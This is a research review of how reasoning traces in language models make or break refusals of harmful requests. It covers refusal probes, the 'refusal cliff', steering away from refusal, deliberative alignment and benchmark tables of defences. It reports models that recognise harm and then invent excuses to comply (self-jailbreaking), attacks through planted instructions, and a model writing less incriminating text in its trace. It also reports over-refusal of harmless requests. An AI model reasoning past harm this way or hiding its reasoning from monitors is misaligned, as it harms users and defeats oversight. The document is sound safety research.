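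The best test would combine the two approaches by running a probe at the first token, letting the model write many complete traces from there, and checking whether the probe's confidence matches how often the model refuses. A request that the model refuses in 60% of traces should get a score near 0.6. Researchers would also need to report results for clear and borderline requests separately.

Both studies used open models with 7 to 20 billion weights for these experiments, far smaller than the leading commercial systems. Ri and colleagues' valley also appeared in a 32-billion-weight model, but that measurement shows only when outcomes are readable and does not establish when they are final.

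### Switching reasoning on and off

Comparing a model's answers with and without a reasoning trace does not require interpreting activations. Ri and colleagues generated 32 answers to each request in each mode and took the more common outcome. Between 70% and 97% of requests had the same outcome in both modes, depending on the model and on whether the requests were harmful.

No model improved on both harmless and harmful requests with reasoning on. Qwen, Olmo and Phi mostly changed from refusal to compliance, which helped with harmless requests and hurt with harmful ones. GPT-OSS changed in the other direction. Reasoning therefore changed how cautious the models were without clearly improving their judgement.

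Reasoning can affect a model's refusals even when the outcome counts as unchanged. A request that went from 17 refusals in 32 to 32 in 32 would count as unchanged, although the model had become much more consistent. Ri and colleagues therefore also counted smaller shifts and found similar results overall, with Phi a mild exception. A model could also reach the same answer by recognition in one mode and by deliberation in the other. The comparison measures the total effect of reasoning, but not when the model decides.

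*Beyond SFT* (2025) likewise reports that models whose reasoning can be switched on or off were less safe with it on. *When does chain-of-thought improve safety?* (2026) extends the comparison to larger and closed models, using five pairs of reasoning and ordinary models. It scores each model by subtracting its refusal rate on harmless requests from its refusal rate on harmful ones, so a perfect model scores 1 and a model that refuses everything scores 0.

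| Reasoning model | Ordinary model | Reasoning score | Ordinary score |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek R1 | DeepSeek V3 | 0.71 | 0.54 |
| QwQ 32B | Qwen 2.5 72B | 0.74 | 0.72 |
| Qwen3 235B Thinking | Qwen3 235B Instruct | 0.43 | 0.65 |
| o4-mini | GPT-4.1 Mini | 0.47 | 0.83 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.52 | 0.65 |

Only DeepSeek's reasoning model was clearly better than its counterpart. The researchers treat the Gemini and QwQ differences as inconclusive. Most of the pairs differ in training or size, so the results do not isolate the effect of writing a trace. The two Qwen3 models are the closest match because they share a base model, and the version without reasoning did better on both harmful and harmless requests.

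The researchers also sorted 2,844 traces by their approach to the request. When models weighed whether to comply in their traces, they reached the right outcome for 81% of harmful requests and 81% of harmless ones. When they assessed the request but treated the decision as obvious, they were right for 97% of harmless requests but only 61% of harmful ones. Clearer requests may produce simpler traces, so weighing the decision may not have caused the better results on harmful requests. In Qwen3 Thinking, 79% of the errors followed traces that appeared to weigh both sides, so text that looks like deliberation doesn't guarantee a sound decision.

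It can also be hard to switch reasoning off cleanly. In another experiment in the study, five of seven reasoning models could not suppress their traces. Models with a built-in switch avoid this problem, but besides removing the trace, the switch may also select behaviour that the developer trained separately.

### Trace length as evidence

Trace length is weaker evidence about the decision. *Reasoning Models Think Themselves Into Trouble*, from Failure First, a project that tests models with adversarial inputs, reports that models used an average of 1,288 reasoning tokens before complying fully, 861 before complying partially and 737 before refusing. In a separate analysis, Failure First calls refusal a "fast-path pattern" that a model needs extra reasoning to overcome.

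Compliant and refusing traces overlap a lot in length. Failure First reports an effect size of 0.374, so the averages differ by a little over a third of a standard deviation. If trace lengths were normally distributed, a randomly chosen compliant trace would be longer than a randomly chosen refusing one only about 60% of the time. Total length also doesn't show when a model decided to refuse. A trace of 737 tokens is several paragraphs long, and the decision could come in the first or the last.

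Compliant traces may also be longer because the model uses them to plan its answer, whereas a refusal needs little planning. The extra tokens could therefore come after the decision to comply and play no part in causing it.

Combining different models can create such a difference by itself. Suppose one model always writes 2,000 tokens and complies with 80 of 100 requests, while another always writes 500 tokens and complies with 20 of 100. Compliant traces would average 1,700 tokens and refusing traces 800, even though length is unrelated to the outcome within either model. The type of attack could have a similar effect, since a model may need more text to decode a disguised request and may also be more likely to comply with it.

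In *When AI Models Know They Shouldn't But Do Anyway*, Wedd divides traces from the same project by whether they mention a safety concern. Traces that mentioned one averaged 1,302 tokens when the model complied at least partly and 588 when it refused. Wedd interprets the extra text as self-persuasion. But the data combine 24 models, and more than half of the traces come from three very small ones. Wedd also detects concern by searching for words such as "harmful" or "illegal", which a longer trace has more chances to contain. Some compliance labels come from a simple rule that, according to Wedd, often labels non-compliant answers as compliant.

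The same problem arises outside safety. *Inverse Scaling in Test Time Compute* studies tasks on which models do worse when they reason for longer. A reader discussing the paper pointed out that confusion could cause both the long traces and the errors. Likewise, a difficult or ambiguous request might both lengthen the trace and make compliance more likely, even if neither causes the other.

A fairer comparison would use many traces from one model for the same request. Researchers can also change the length directly. When Ri and colleagues made their four models keep reasoning past the point where they would normally stop, the rates of refusal and compliance barely changed.

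## How a reasoning trace can lose or rebuild a refusal

A model can show strong internal signs of refusing a request, reason about it for several paragraphs and then comply. If the outcome is still open when the model starts writing, something in the trace must determine it. Several studies have looked for the cause, and they place the loss of the refusal at different points.

### The refusal cliff

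*Refusal Falls off a Cliff* used a probe to follow refusal through the traces of open reasoning models. The researchers trained the probe on harmful requests from AdvBench that the model had refused, and on harmless requests with ordinary answers from UltraChat, a collection of chat conversations. They identified refusals by phrases such as "I'm sorry" near the start of the answer. Each example included the model's trace and the markers that close it, and the probe read the last layer's activations at the final token. It classified more than 95% of held-out examples correctly.

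The researchers then applied the probe to every token, from the start of the request to the end of the trace. In models that often complied with harmful requests, the estimated probability of refusal rose gradually and levelled off at about the same level as in safer models of the same family. It then fell abruptly over the last few tokens, around the closing markers, a drop the researchers call the refusal cliff. Safer models showed little or no cliff, and in some of them the estimated probability rose at the end.

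The researchers interpret the plateau as an intention to refuse that the model later suppresses, but it may instead reflect recognition of harm. Every refusal in the training data followed a harmful request, and every ordinary answer followed a harmless one, so the data could not train the probe to distinguish refusal from recognition of harm. Zhao, Huang and colleagues had shown that a model can keep registering harm without refusing. The probe was also trained only on activations from the end of the trace, so its readings from the middle are less well supported.

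The closing markers are the same in every trace, so any information about the request must reach them from earlier text. Attention layers move this information through many separate units called heads. The researchers applied the probe separately to each head's contribution at the cliff. A few heads, mostly in deeper layers, pushed the score strongly towards compliance. When they silenced 3% of the heads, attack success fell below 10%.

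That result is stronger evidence than the curve because silencing heads changed the models' answers. But the test counted only harmful answers, so a model that had become more cautious about everything would also have done well. The researchers warn that silencing heads can damage other abilities, and silencing too many can stop a model from producing coherent text. They also found that cutting the trace short reduced the cliff and led to more refusals, which suggests that the reasoning contributes to the loss.

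They also used the cliff to choose training data. For each example, they subtracted the refusal score at the end of the trace from the score at the plateau. A hypothetical request with a plateau of 0.9 and a final score of 0.2 would have a drop of 0.7. They then fine-tuned two distilled DeepSeek models on the 700 examples with the largest drops, about 1.7% of a safety dataset of 40,000. The table compares attack success on two tests after training on this set and on others.

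| Training examples | JailbreakBench, Llama-8B | JailbreakBench, Qwen-7B | WildJailbreak, Llama-8B | WildJailbreak, Qwen-7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 32.0% | 31.2% | 19.0% | 38.0% |
| All 40,000 | 2.5% | 1.0% | 2.0% | 1.0% |
| 5,600 chosen by a guard model | 4.0% | 1.5% | 6.5% | 1.8% |
| 700 with the largest cliffs | 5.0% | 3.0% | 6.0% | 6.0% |

The full dataset still gave the lowest rates, but the 700 examples produced most of the improvement. They also lowered the models' scores on a general-knowledge test by at most one percentage point, compared with 2.0 to 2.5 points for the full dataset. The large effect of so few examples makes sense if the models could already recognise harm and only had to relearn to act on it.

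### Models that reason past a harm they have recognised

A trace sometimes shows how a refusal is lost. In *Self-Jailbreaking*, Yong and Bach (2026) studied models that had been further trained on harmless mathematics, science or coding problems. Asked for a plan to steal customers' credit card details, one of these models wrote that this was a serious crime. It then supposed that the user might be a security professional testing defences, which the request had not mentioned, and supplied the plan. Yong and Bach call this self-jailbreaking because the model itself produces the kind of excuse that people write into adversarial inputs.

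The models complied with fewer than 5% of 313 harmful requests before the reasoning training and 60% to 95% after it. These rates include mostly unhelpful replies that contained one useful detail. Self-jailbreaking appeared in roughly 20% to 60% of the cases where the models complied, so it explains only part of the increase. GPT-5 identified the self-jailbreaking, and its labels agreed well with human labels on 250 traces.

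The models probably did not copy their excuses from the new training data. One of them, s1.1, learned from only 1,000 reasoning examples, and Yong and Bach did not find frequent self-jailbreaking phrases such as "maybe the user" or "hypothetical" in those examples.

The models could also still recognize harmful requests. In more than 85% of self-jailbreaking cases, the trace correctly described the request as harmful or illegal. When Yong and Bach asked three of the models directly whether each request was safe, the models answered "unsafe" 95% to 99% of the time. But the question came right after the request, so the answers don't show how a model represents the request after writing several sentences of excuses.

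To measure that, Yong and Bach computed one direction for compliance and another for perceived harm. They used opposing system prompts to get opposite answers from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the chat model from which s1.1-7B was made, and compared the activations. They then tracked how far each sentence of a trace moved s1.1-7B along the two directions.

An excuse might coincide with a change that was already under way rather than cause it. To test this, Yong and Bach stopped the model at each self-jailbreaking sentence and had it regenerate the sentence until it contained no excuse, leaving the preceding text unchanged. The table gives the average changes over 102 hand-labelled cases. The units are arbitrary, so only the comparison between rows matters.

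| Sentence | Change in compliance | Change in perceived harm |
|---|---|---|
| Self-jailbreaking | +3.1 | −2.9 |
| Rewritten without the excuse | −0.2 | +0.1 |

The excuse itself therefore shifts the model's activations. Yong and Bach used steering to test whether that shift causes the harmful answer. Without steering, about 90% of the answers outlined how to do what the request asked. Adding the perceived-harm direction just after the excuse made the model refuse more often, and larger additions produced more refusals. A strong enough harm signal can evidently restore a refusal at that point. But adding a harmfulness direction can also make chat models refuse harmless requests, so the experiment does not prove that the earlier fall in perceived harm caused the model to comply.

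Some of the change also came before the trace. At the last token of the prompt, s1.1-7B already scored much higher on the compliance direction than the original chat model. Reasoning training had shifted the model toward compliance, and the excuses in its trace then shifted it further.

In *When Models Outthink Their Safety*, Mao, Zhang and colleagues (2025) independently found the same failure at a higher rate. They sampled 2,000 requests from WildJailbreak and checked whether the model identified the risk in each trace. In nearly 80% of the unsafe answers they analysed, and 93.7% of those from DeepSeek-R1, the model had identified the harm and then overridden that assessment.

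The two studies' results differ partly because their definitions differ. In more than 55% of Mao and colleagues' cases, the model decided that adding a warning would be enough and answered anyway. Yong and Bach looked for sentences that excuse the request. Mao and colleagues' closest category, in which the model reinterprets the request as benign, made up 41% of DeepSeek-R1's cases, or about 38% of all its unsafe answers. That share is well inside Yong and Bach's range, although the two studies used different requests and mostly different models.

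A model that warns about a request and then answers it may still represent the request as harmful but fail to refuse, as some chat models do. Raising perceived harm might help less in these cases than in those where the trace makes excuses for answering. Mao and colleagues conclude that models have not learned clearly enough when to withhold an answer altogether.

A trace can weaken a refusal without discussing the request. Zhao, Fu and colleagues (2025) report in *Chain-of-Thought Hijacking* that long, harmless reasoning dilutes the refusal signal as attention shifts away from the harmful words.

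Self-jailbreaking was easy to repair in s1.1-7B. Yong and Bach retrained the model from the original chat model, adding 50 randomly chosen examples of reasoning about safety policies to its 1,000 ordinary training examples. The new version refused more than 95% of harmful requests and kept its scores in mathematics and science. Yet about 37% of its safe answers still followed a trace that contained self-jailbreaking. The training had made the model less compliant overall, so it could refuse even after producing an excuse to comply. A monitor that flagged every such excuse would therefore flag many cases in which the model went on to refuse.

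The success of 50 random examples suggests that the 700-example repair of the refusal cliff may have worked largely because models need little data to recover, however the examples are chosen. The two repairs are not quite comparable, because Yong and Bach mixed their examples into the reasoning training, while the cliff study fine-tuned models that were already trained.

### Keeping, removing and rewriting the trace

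In self-jailbreaking, a trace undermines a refusal. In *Beyond a Single Direction*, Yang and colleagues started from the opposite case: 100 harmful requests that DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B always refused in their set-up. They computed a refusal direction at the end of the request, much as Arditi and colleagues had done for chat models, and used it to steer the model away from refusal. They then varied what happened to the trace.

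| Steering | Trace | Compliance |
|---|---|---|
| None | Original | 0% |
| Away from refusal | Original | 39% |
| Away from refusal | Removed | 70% |
| Away from refusal | Written anew under steering | 94% |
| None | The one written under steering | 48% |

The second and third rows show that the trace protects the refusal. Steering changed the outcome for 39 requests with the original trace in place, but for 70 after the researchers removed it. The model reads its trace as it writes the answer, so reasons for refusing in the trace can rebuild a signal that steering has weakened. A direction taken from the end of the trace worked little better than the first one, with 43% compliance.

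The table has no result for removing the trace without steering. The researchers chose these requests because the model refused them with a trace, and it might comply with some of them without one. Any such cases would make the trace look more protective than it is, but the effect is probably small, since cutting traces short led to more refusals in the cliff study.

In the last row, the researchers had switched the steering off, so only the text of the trace differed from the first row. Changing the trace was enough to reverse some refusals, and compliance rose from 0% to 48%. The paper's abstract describes this as retaining 48% of the effect, but 48% is the compliance rate, which is about half of the 94% reached with steering and a new trace together.

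Text and activations also reinforce each other. Steering while keeping the original trace changed the outcome for 39 requests, and using the new trace without steering changed it for 48, which makes at most 87 different requests. With steering and the new trace combined, the model complied with 94, so at least seven requests needed both. To overturn a refusal reliably in this model, an intervention has to change both the trace and the activations.

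These results are consistent with self-jailbreaking if a trace tends to strengthen whichever outcome it leads towards, refusal or compliance. Yang and colleagues chose requests that the model refused, so the original traces led towards refusal, while Yong and Bach examined traces that had turned towards compliance. Whether reasoning makes a model safer or less safe would then depend on how often its traces turn towards compliance and how strongly those traces affect its answer.

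The experiment covers one small distilled model. Its compliance rates varied with the layer steered, and the table gives the highest. The model gave only one answer per request, always choosing the most probable next token, so we cannot tell from the results how close each outcome was. Yang and colleagues noticed that ethical reasons were prominent in the original traces and absent from the steered ones, but they did not test whether those reasons caused the refusals. The part of the trace that causes a refusal might be quite short, since Yamaguchi and colleagues found that in this same model the first sentence often determines the outcome.

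### Why the signal curves disagree

Three studies have plotted a refusal signal against position in the trace, and their curves look incompatible. The cliff study finds a strong signal that collapses at the end. Ri and colleagues find one that is strong at both ends and weak in the middle. *First Token Matters*, by a different group also called Yang and colleagues, finds a sharp drop at the first token the model writes. Much of the disagreement arises because the three signals compare different things.

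| Curve | What the signal compares | Weakest point |
|---|---|---|
| Cliff | Refused harmful requests with answered ordinary ones | Last few tokens |
| Valley | Traces that end in refusal with traces that end in compliance | Middle of the trace |
| Early drop | A chat model with and without its safety-related heads | First token written |

Ri and colleagues measure the gap between refusing and complying traces relative to the spread within each group. This shows how easy the two groups are to tell apart, but not whether the model is closer to refusing or complying. Suppose that midway through the trace, the average refusal score is 0.9 for requests the model will refuse and 0.8 for those it will answer, and that at the end the scores are 0.9 and 0.1. The second group's score would drop sharply, while the gap between the groups would grow from 0.1 to 0.8, so the measure would rise if the spread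 stayed the same. The fall in one study and the rise in the other could therefore reflect the same change.

Yang and colleagues measured the early drop using directions from ordinary chat models. They identified attention heads that affected whether the chat model began its answer with "Sure" or with "I", as in "I'm sorry". They then disabled these heads and computed the directions from the resulting change in activations. The signal therefore probably reflects, in part, how likely a model is to open with a refusal phrase. Because the distilled models usually open with "Okay" even when they go on to refuse, the signal could drop at that point while the model still represented the request as harmful.

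The results for harmless requests give this explanation some support. When the request was harmless, the signal also dropped at the first token in the distilled Llama model but stayed fairly stable in the distilled Qwen model. However, the borrowed directions do affect refusal. Steering the Llama model along them lowered attack success from 45% to 21%, and steering the opposite way raised it to 75%.

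Differences between models cannot explain the whole disagreement, because the cliff and early-drop studies both tested these two distilled models. If the cliff probe mainly detects harm and the borrowed directions mainly detect readiness to refuse, the harm signal can stay high in a trace where the refusal signal is low. With their borrowed directions, Yong and Bach find a third kind of loss, which occurs at individual sentences that excuse the request.

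A refusal may also be vulnerable at more than one point. Changing the first token of a trace made the distilled models comply less often, as did silencing attention heads that act at the end of the trace. Both locations therefore matter, but neither result shows that the refusal was lost at only one of them.

Readings at single tokens are also noisy. In *Monitoring the Internal Monologue*, Chrabąszcz, Szymczyk and colleagues (2026) trained probes on seven reasoning models to predict whether the final answer would be harmful. When a probe read one token at a time, its estimate moved by an average of 0.26 between neighbouring tokens, on a scale from 0 to 1. Taking the average or maximum of the activations over all the tokens so far made the estimates much steadier and raised the average AUROC from 0.72 to more than 0.91.

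The cliff, the valley and the early drop all come from readings at single positions, averaged over many requests. Averaging removes much of the noise from the overall curve, but a sudden fall in one trace may just be noise. A monitor could use a running average over the tokens in a trace, but the last five tokens of a 1,000-token trace contribute only 0.5% of that average, so it could miss a refusal that failed at the very end.

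## Training models to reason about safety

Yong and Bach repaired a model by adding 50 examples of reasoning about safety policies to its training. AI companies use the same idea on a much larger scale, training models to work through a written policy in the trace before they answer. This training protects a model only if its reasoning is sound. If the reasoning misinterprets the policy or justifies ignoring it, as in self-jailbreaking, the model can give a harmful answer even though it has learned the rule.

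### How deliberative alignment works

*Deliberative Alignment* (Guan, Joglekar and colleagues at OpenAI, 2024) introduced the best-known method for training models to reason about safety, and the company used it on its o1 reasoning models. The method teaches a model the text of the safety rules, whereas ordinary safety training shows it examples of good and bad answers and leaves it to infer the rules.

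The process starts with written policies for different kinds of request, such as those about self-harm or fraud. Each policy sets out what the model should refuse, what it should answer and how. The researchers give a reasoning model a request and the relevant policy, and the model writes a trace that applies the policy and then an answer. A second model, the judge, also reads the policy and scores the results, and the researchers keep only those that score well.

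Researchers then delete the policy from the prompt and fine-tune the model on the request, the reasoning trace and the answer. The model has to reproduce reasoning about a policy it can no longer see, so it has to learn what the policy contains. For example, someone who asks how much of a medicine is dangerous might be a worried parent or a person at risk. In the trace, the model would recall what the policy requires in each case before choosing a reply.

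The last step is reinforcement learning. The model answers more requests, and a judge with access to the policy rewards answers that follow it. The judge does not see the traces at this stage. If it rewarded traces for looking safe, the model might learn to write reassuring reasoning that has little to do with its answer.

Training on whole traces gives the model much more to learn than a stock opening, so its refusals should depend less on the first words of the answer. But they can come to depend on the first words of the trace instead, as seems to have happened in the distilled DeepSeek models. Guan and colleagues report that o1 resisted more jailbreaks than the older GPT-4o and also refused fewer harmless requests. The two models differ in many other ways, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the method.

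OpenAI still relies on this approach. Its *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), the safety report for that model, says that reasoning helps models follow specific policies and resist attempts to bypass them. According to the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), OpenAI teaches the newer model to understand the Model Spec, its published rules for model behaviour, by having it work through many varied examples.

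The Astra card also reports that Astra can control what it writes in its trace better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and is less likely to include incriminating information there. A trace that applies the policy correctly is therefore weaker evidence that the policy determined the answer.

### Longer reasoning and resistance to attack

If reasoning makes a model safer, attacks should fail more often when the model reasons for longer. Zaremba, Nitishinskaya and colleagues (2025) tested this on o1-preview and o1-mini in *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness*. They varied how much computation the models used for reasoning and the attacker's effort, measured for instance by the length of the attack or the number of attempts. They did not train the models against any of the attacks.

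Most of the tasks had one clearly correct response. In one, the model had to solve an arithmetic problem and ignore a marked block of text, in which the attacker tried to make it answer 42 or add one to the correct result. In another, the model looked up a fact on a web page where the attacker had planted instructions to output a particular word. In many of these tests, the attack success rate fell towards zero as the model reasoned more. In some, the rate first rose, which fits earlier evidence that a model needs a minimum amount of computation to follow the attacker's instructions.

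The results were less encouraging for harmful requests. Attackers often found a wording that the policy did not clearly forbid, and when they did, more reasoning did not lower their success rate. Even human raters often disagreed about whether an answer gave general information about a harm or enough detail to help someone cause it.

Zaremba and colleagues explain the difference by listing what a safe response requires. There has to be a policy, and the model has to separate instructions from other text, know the policy, and apply it to unfamiliar cases. Longer reasoning helps the model apply the policy, and deliberative alignment also helps the model know it. Neither can fix a vague policy. The benefit also depends on the model using the extra time to reason, and the researchers devised an attack that tries to make it reason less.

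### Thirty tokens of reasoning

Even a very short reasoning trace can help when the correct response is clear. *Too Fast to Doubt?* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2026) studied decision models, which choose an action, such as clicking a button, without writing any reasoning first. It tested four of these models on 1,440 artificial browser tasks, mostly small calculations using numbers shown on a page.

On clean pages, the models chose correctly 91% of the time on average. The researchers then added a comment to each page, giving either a false answer or a false explanation of what the numbers meant. At least one of the two comments led the model to the attacker's choice in 81% of tasks.

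For 48 of the tasks, they also compared the decision version of GPT-6 Luna, an OpenAI model, with a chat version built on the same base model. The table shows how often each version chose correctly when the page contained a false comment.

| Version of GPT-6 Luna | Ordinary instructions | Told to treat outside claims cautiously |
|---|---|---|
| Decision version | 29.2% | 38.5% |
| Chat, reasoning off | 54.2% | 68.8% |
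| Chat, low reasoning effort | 83.3% | 95.8% |
| Chat, high reasoning effort | 92.7% | 99.0% |

At low effort, the chat version used fewer than 30 reasoning tokens on average. This short reasoning step added 27 percentage points, or 29 with the ordinary instructions, which is a large effect for a sentence or two of text. The researchers present the paper's headline result, a rise from 38.5% to 95.8%, as the benefit of this step, but 30 of those 57 points came from switching to the chat version with reasoning still off.

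Switching from the decision version to the chat version also accounts for much of the delay. The decision version took 0.29 seconds with the cautious instructions. The chat version took 1.19 seconds without reasoning and 1.94 seconds with low-effort reasoning.

The experiment tests decisions about facts rather than refusals. When a comment claims that 2 is greater than 3, the model can check the claim against the numbers themselves. With a borderline request, the model seldom has anything comparable to check against, because it has to judge what the person intends and how an answer might be used. The results therefore support Zaremba and colleagues' finding for clear tasks, but they do not show that 30 tokens would fix a model's refusals.

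### Drafting an answer and then checking it

A disguised request can be hard to judge even when the answer would be plainly harmful. Answer-Then-Check, a training method presented at the 2026 International Conference on Learning Representations, therefore trains a model to draft an answer in its trace, judge whether the draft is safe, and only then decide what to tell the user.

The method suits attacks that hide the purpose of a request, because a draft answer can make that purpose explicit. *Any-Depth Alignment* also found that signs of recognising harm grow stronger as a harmful answer goes on. The method's developers report that it improves resistance to jailbreaks and reduces over-refusal.

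The check is still limited by the model's judgement. Mao and colleagues found models that identified a harm in their traces and answered anyway, and a model could likewise recognize that its own draft is harmful and still send it. Drafting also uses extra computation on every request. Even when the check works, the harmful draft remains in the trace, where anyone with access can read it.

### When the attacker can read the trace

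In *Does More Inference-Time Compute Really Help Robustness?*, Wu, Xiang and colleagues (2025) point out that earlier work had assumed that the reasoning trace was hidden. They tested 12 open reasoning models with 7 to 32 billion weights. They controlled the length of the reasoning by cutting it off at a limit between 100 and 16,000 tokens and prompting the model to continue if it tried to stop early.

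They first scored only the final answers, as if the reasoning trace were hidden. More reasoning generally helped the models ignore instructions planted in a document and avoid revealing a secret key contained in their own instructions. One model, QwQ-32B, ignored about 35% of the planted instructions at the shortest reasoning limit and about 75% at the longest. But longer reasoning hardly changed how often the models refused harmful requests. Qwen3-8B refused about 70% of them at every limit.

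The prompts probably explain much of this contrast. In the first two tests, the prompts included the rule, for instance by telling the model not to follow any other instructions in the document. In the test of harmful requests, the model had to rely on what it had learned in training. Wu and colleagues suggest that harmful requests are also more ambiguous. Their result agrees with those of Zaremba and colleagues and of Ri and colleagues, who found that forcing models to reason past their natural stopping point barely changed refusal rates.

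Wu and colleagues then scored the reasoning traces, counting any trace that contained unsafe material as a failure, regardless of the final answer. By this measure, longer reasoning made every result worse. For a distilled DeepSeek model with 14 billion weights, robustness to planted instructions fell from about 90% to below 20%. On harmful requests, the models' robustness fell by 20% to 40%.

A simple formula gives the intuition. If every token has at least a probability p of revealing something unsafe, the probability that a trace of L tokens does so is at least

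1 − (1 − p)^L

If each token has a one in 10,000 chance of revealing something, the chance of this happening at least once is about 1% in a 100-token trace and 80% in a 16,000-token trace. The real risk varies from token to token, but a longer trace always has more opportunities to reveal something.

How much this matters depends on what the attacker wants. A secret key in the trace is as useful to a thief as one in the answer, but a planted instruction that the model mentions in its trace and then ignores may do no harm. The researchers warn that hiding the trace is only a partial solution, because attackers can sometimes extract hidden reasoning, and a model that uses tools while it reasons can act before it answers.

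### Nine defences on four models

Zaremba et al. and Wu et al. varied the amount of reasoning. Ri et al. tested the four open reasoning models from their probe experiments with nine defences meant to improve the content of the reasoning.

Three of the defences add text to the trace without retraining the model. SafePath-ZS starts the trace with a short safety reminder, PSR makes the model stop periodically to reflect on its output, and SafeRemind inserts reminders where the model seems about to commit to a decision.

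The other six retrain the model:

- STAR-1 uses about 1,000 examples of reasoning based on safety policies, which makes it the closest of the six to deliberative alignment.
- R1-ACT adds an explicit assessment of harm to the training traces.
- SafeKey encourages a key sentence in which the model recognises the danger.
- ThinkSafe steers the model towards refusal, collects the safety reasoning that it then writes, and trains it on that reasoning.
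- STAIR, the method for replacing instinctive refusals with step-by-step analysis, rewards good reasoning steps and trains on pairs of better and worse responses.
- RAPO also trains on pairs, and prefers traces whose amount of safety analysis matches the risk of the request.

The table gives attack success and over-refusal for two of the four models. The gap is the percentage of harmful requests refused minus the percentage of harmless requests refused, so a larger gap is better.

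| Defence | Qwen3-8B, attack success | Qwen3-8B, over-refusal | Qwen3-8B, gap | GPT-OSS-20B, attack success | GPT-OSS-20B, over-refusal | GPT-OSS-20B, gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 86.9% | 6.0% | 7.1 | 26.5% | 44.9% | 28.6 |
| PSR | 86.9% | 6.1% | 7.0 | 29.8% | 42.7% | 27.5 |
| SafeRemind | 80.8% | 11.0% | 8.2 | 21.3% | 49.2% | 29.5 |
| SafePath-ZS | 68.2% | 13.5% | 18.3 | 22.5% | 48.8% | 28.7 |
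| STAR-1 | 41.0% | 45.5% | 13.5 | 71.7% | 14.8% | 13.5 |
| SafeKey | 56.3% | 28.0% | 15.7 | 71.0% | 19.4% | 9.6 |
| R1-ACT | 57.0% | 37.8% | 5.2 | 54.6% | 46.7% | −1.3 |
| ThinkSafe | 30.9% | 44.6% | 24.5 | 18.8% | 52.3% | 28.9 |
| RAPO | 34.7% | 35.0% | 30.3 | 44.0% | 67.5% | −11.5 |
| STAIR | 53.8% | 45.3% | 0.9 | 26.4% | 68.6% | 5.0 |

None of the 36 combinations of model and defence lowered both attack success and over-refusal. On Qwen, ThinkSafe cut attack success by 56 points but raised over-refusal by almost 39. On GPT-OSS, STAR-1 lowered over-refusal but raised attack success, as the model became much more willing to answer everything. A negative gap means the model refused harmless requests more often than harmful ones. This is possible because most of the harmful requests were disguised, while many of the harmless ones were chosen to sound dangerous.

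OpenAI had already trained GPT-OSS to reason about safety rules. STAR-1 and SafeKey train a model on reasoning traces from outside sources, and both raised the success rate of attacks on GPT-OSS to more than 70%. This training may have overwritten behavior that worked better. ThinkSafe uses the model's own traces and changed GPT-OSS much less.

### Better judgement or more refusals

Ri and colleagues conclude that the defences mostly reduce one type of error while increasing the other. Their figures support this for many combinations, but some defences also made the models better at telling harmful requests from harmless ones.

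A wider gap does not by itself show better judgement, because refusing more often can also widen it. Without a defence, Qwen refused only 13% of harmful requests, so its gap could not exceed 13 points however good its judgement was.

A simple model of the decision allows for this. It assumes that each request receives a danger score, that the scores of harmful and harmless requests form two bell curves of equal width, and that the language model refuses everything above a cut-off. Qwen's original error rates imply that the centres of the two curves are only 0.43 standard deviations apart. If the curves stayed the same and the cut-off were lowered until Qwen refused 44.6% of harmless requests, as it did after ThinkSafe, attack success would fall to about 38%.

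ThinkSafe actually brought it down to 30.9%. By this estimate, greater caution accounts for about 49 points of the improvement and better discrimination for about 7.

By the same calculation, RAPO did better on Qwen, where its attack success rate was 34.7% and caution alone would have given 48%. On Olmo-3-7B-Think, RAPO reduced attack success from 70.6% to 17.7%, while over-refusal rose from 21.2% to 49.9%. Caution alone would have left attack success at about 40%, so RAPO substantially improved the model's ability to tell harmful requests from harmless ones, although a model that refuses half of all difficult harmless requests would be frustrating to use. RAPO did not help on GPT-OSS, where attack success and over-refusal both rose.

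STAR-1 made GPT-OSS less cautious and worse at telling harmful requests from harmless ones. Over-refusal fell to 14.8%, but attack success rose to 71.7%. Raising the refusal cut-off to get the same over-refusal rate without STAR-1 would have increased attack success to only about 61%. After STAIR, Qwen refused harmful and harmless requests at almost the same rate (46% and 45%).

These estimates are rough. Real scores need not form two equal bell curves, and the harmful and harmless requests came from different collections.

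### Why ThinkSafe did better in its own tests

Lee, Park and colleagues, who developed ThinkSafe, report more favourable results in their 2026 paper. The choice of test requests probably explains much of the difference. Ri and colleagues left out standard tests of harmful requests because their models already did well on them, and instead used 2,000 adversarial requests from WildJailbreak and 500 from FORTRESS, a set of expert-written requests about national security and public safety.

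Such choices can have a very large effect. Without any added defence, Qwen3-8B refused about 70% of the harmful requests in Wu and colleagues' test but only 13% of those in Ri and colleagues' test.

The harmless requests were difficult too. They came from the hard subset of OR-Bench, from FalseReject, and from CoCoNot, which tests whether a model can tell from context when it should decline. Many requests in tests like these lie close to the line between answering and refusing, so a small increase in caution changes many answers. The same increase can have almost no effect on the results of an easier test.

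The bell curves can also illustrate this. Suppose an easier set of harmless requests has danger scores 1.5 standard deviations lower on average. The shift in cut-off that raised Qwen's over-refusal from 6% to 45% would raise it from 0.1% to 5% on the easier set. Two studies of the same model could therefore reasonably report a small and a large increase in over-refusal.

The hard requests are better for comparing defences because they reveal drawbacks that would not show up in an easy test. An easier and more typical set would better show how often a defence hinders users.

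### Whether the defences add deliberation

Ri and colleagues also checked whether the defences made the reasoning matter more, by again counting the changes of stance and how many of them significantly affected the answer.

The three defences that insert text mostly reduced both counts. In Phi-4-Reasoning, one of them cut the changes of stance by 95%. A safety reminder therefore seems to commit the model to caution for the rest of the trace. That fits the rise in Phi's over-refusal, from 38.5% to more than 70% with each of these defences.

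Retraining with ThinkSafe or STAIR, which use the model's own traces, left the outcome as easy to predict from the first token as before and reduced the number of changes that affected the answer. STAR-1 and SafeKey made the outcome harder to predict, lowering the first-token probe's AUROC by 0.11. They also reduced the total number of changes but largely preserved the number that affected the answer. A larger share of the remaining changes therefore affected the answer, which might mean that the reasoning had become more useful, though not more frequent.

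Counting reversals still misses reasoning that reaches its conclusion without a reversal. To detect it, researchers would have to alter the relevant step, such as the description of the rule, and see whether the answer changed.

### Robustness in OpenAI's 2026 models

The open models in these studies are much smaller than leading commercial ones, whose developers publish their own robustness tests. The GPT-5.6 system card introduced curves showing results across levels of reasoning effort. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026), an update from August, explains that the company runs safety tests on its later ChatGPT models at the lowest reasoning setting, because that represents most use, and runs capability tests at the highest.

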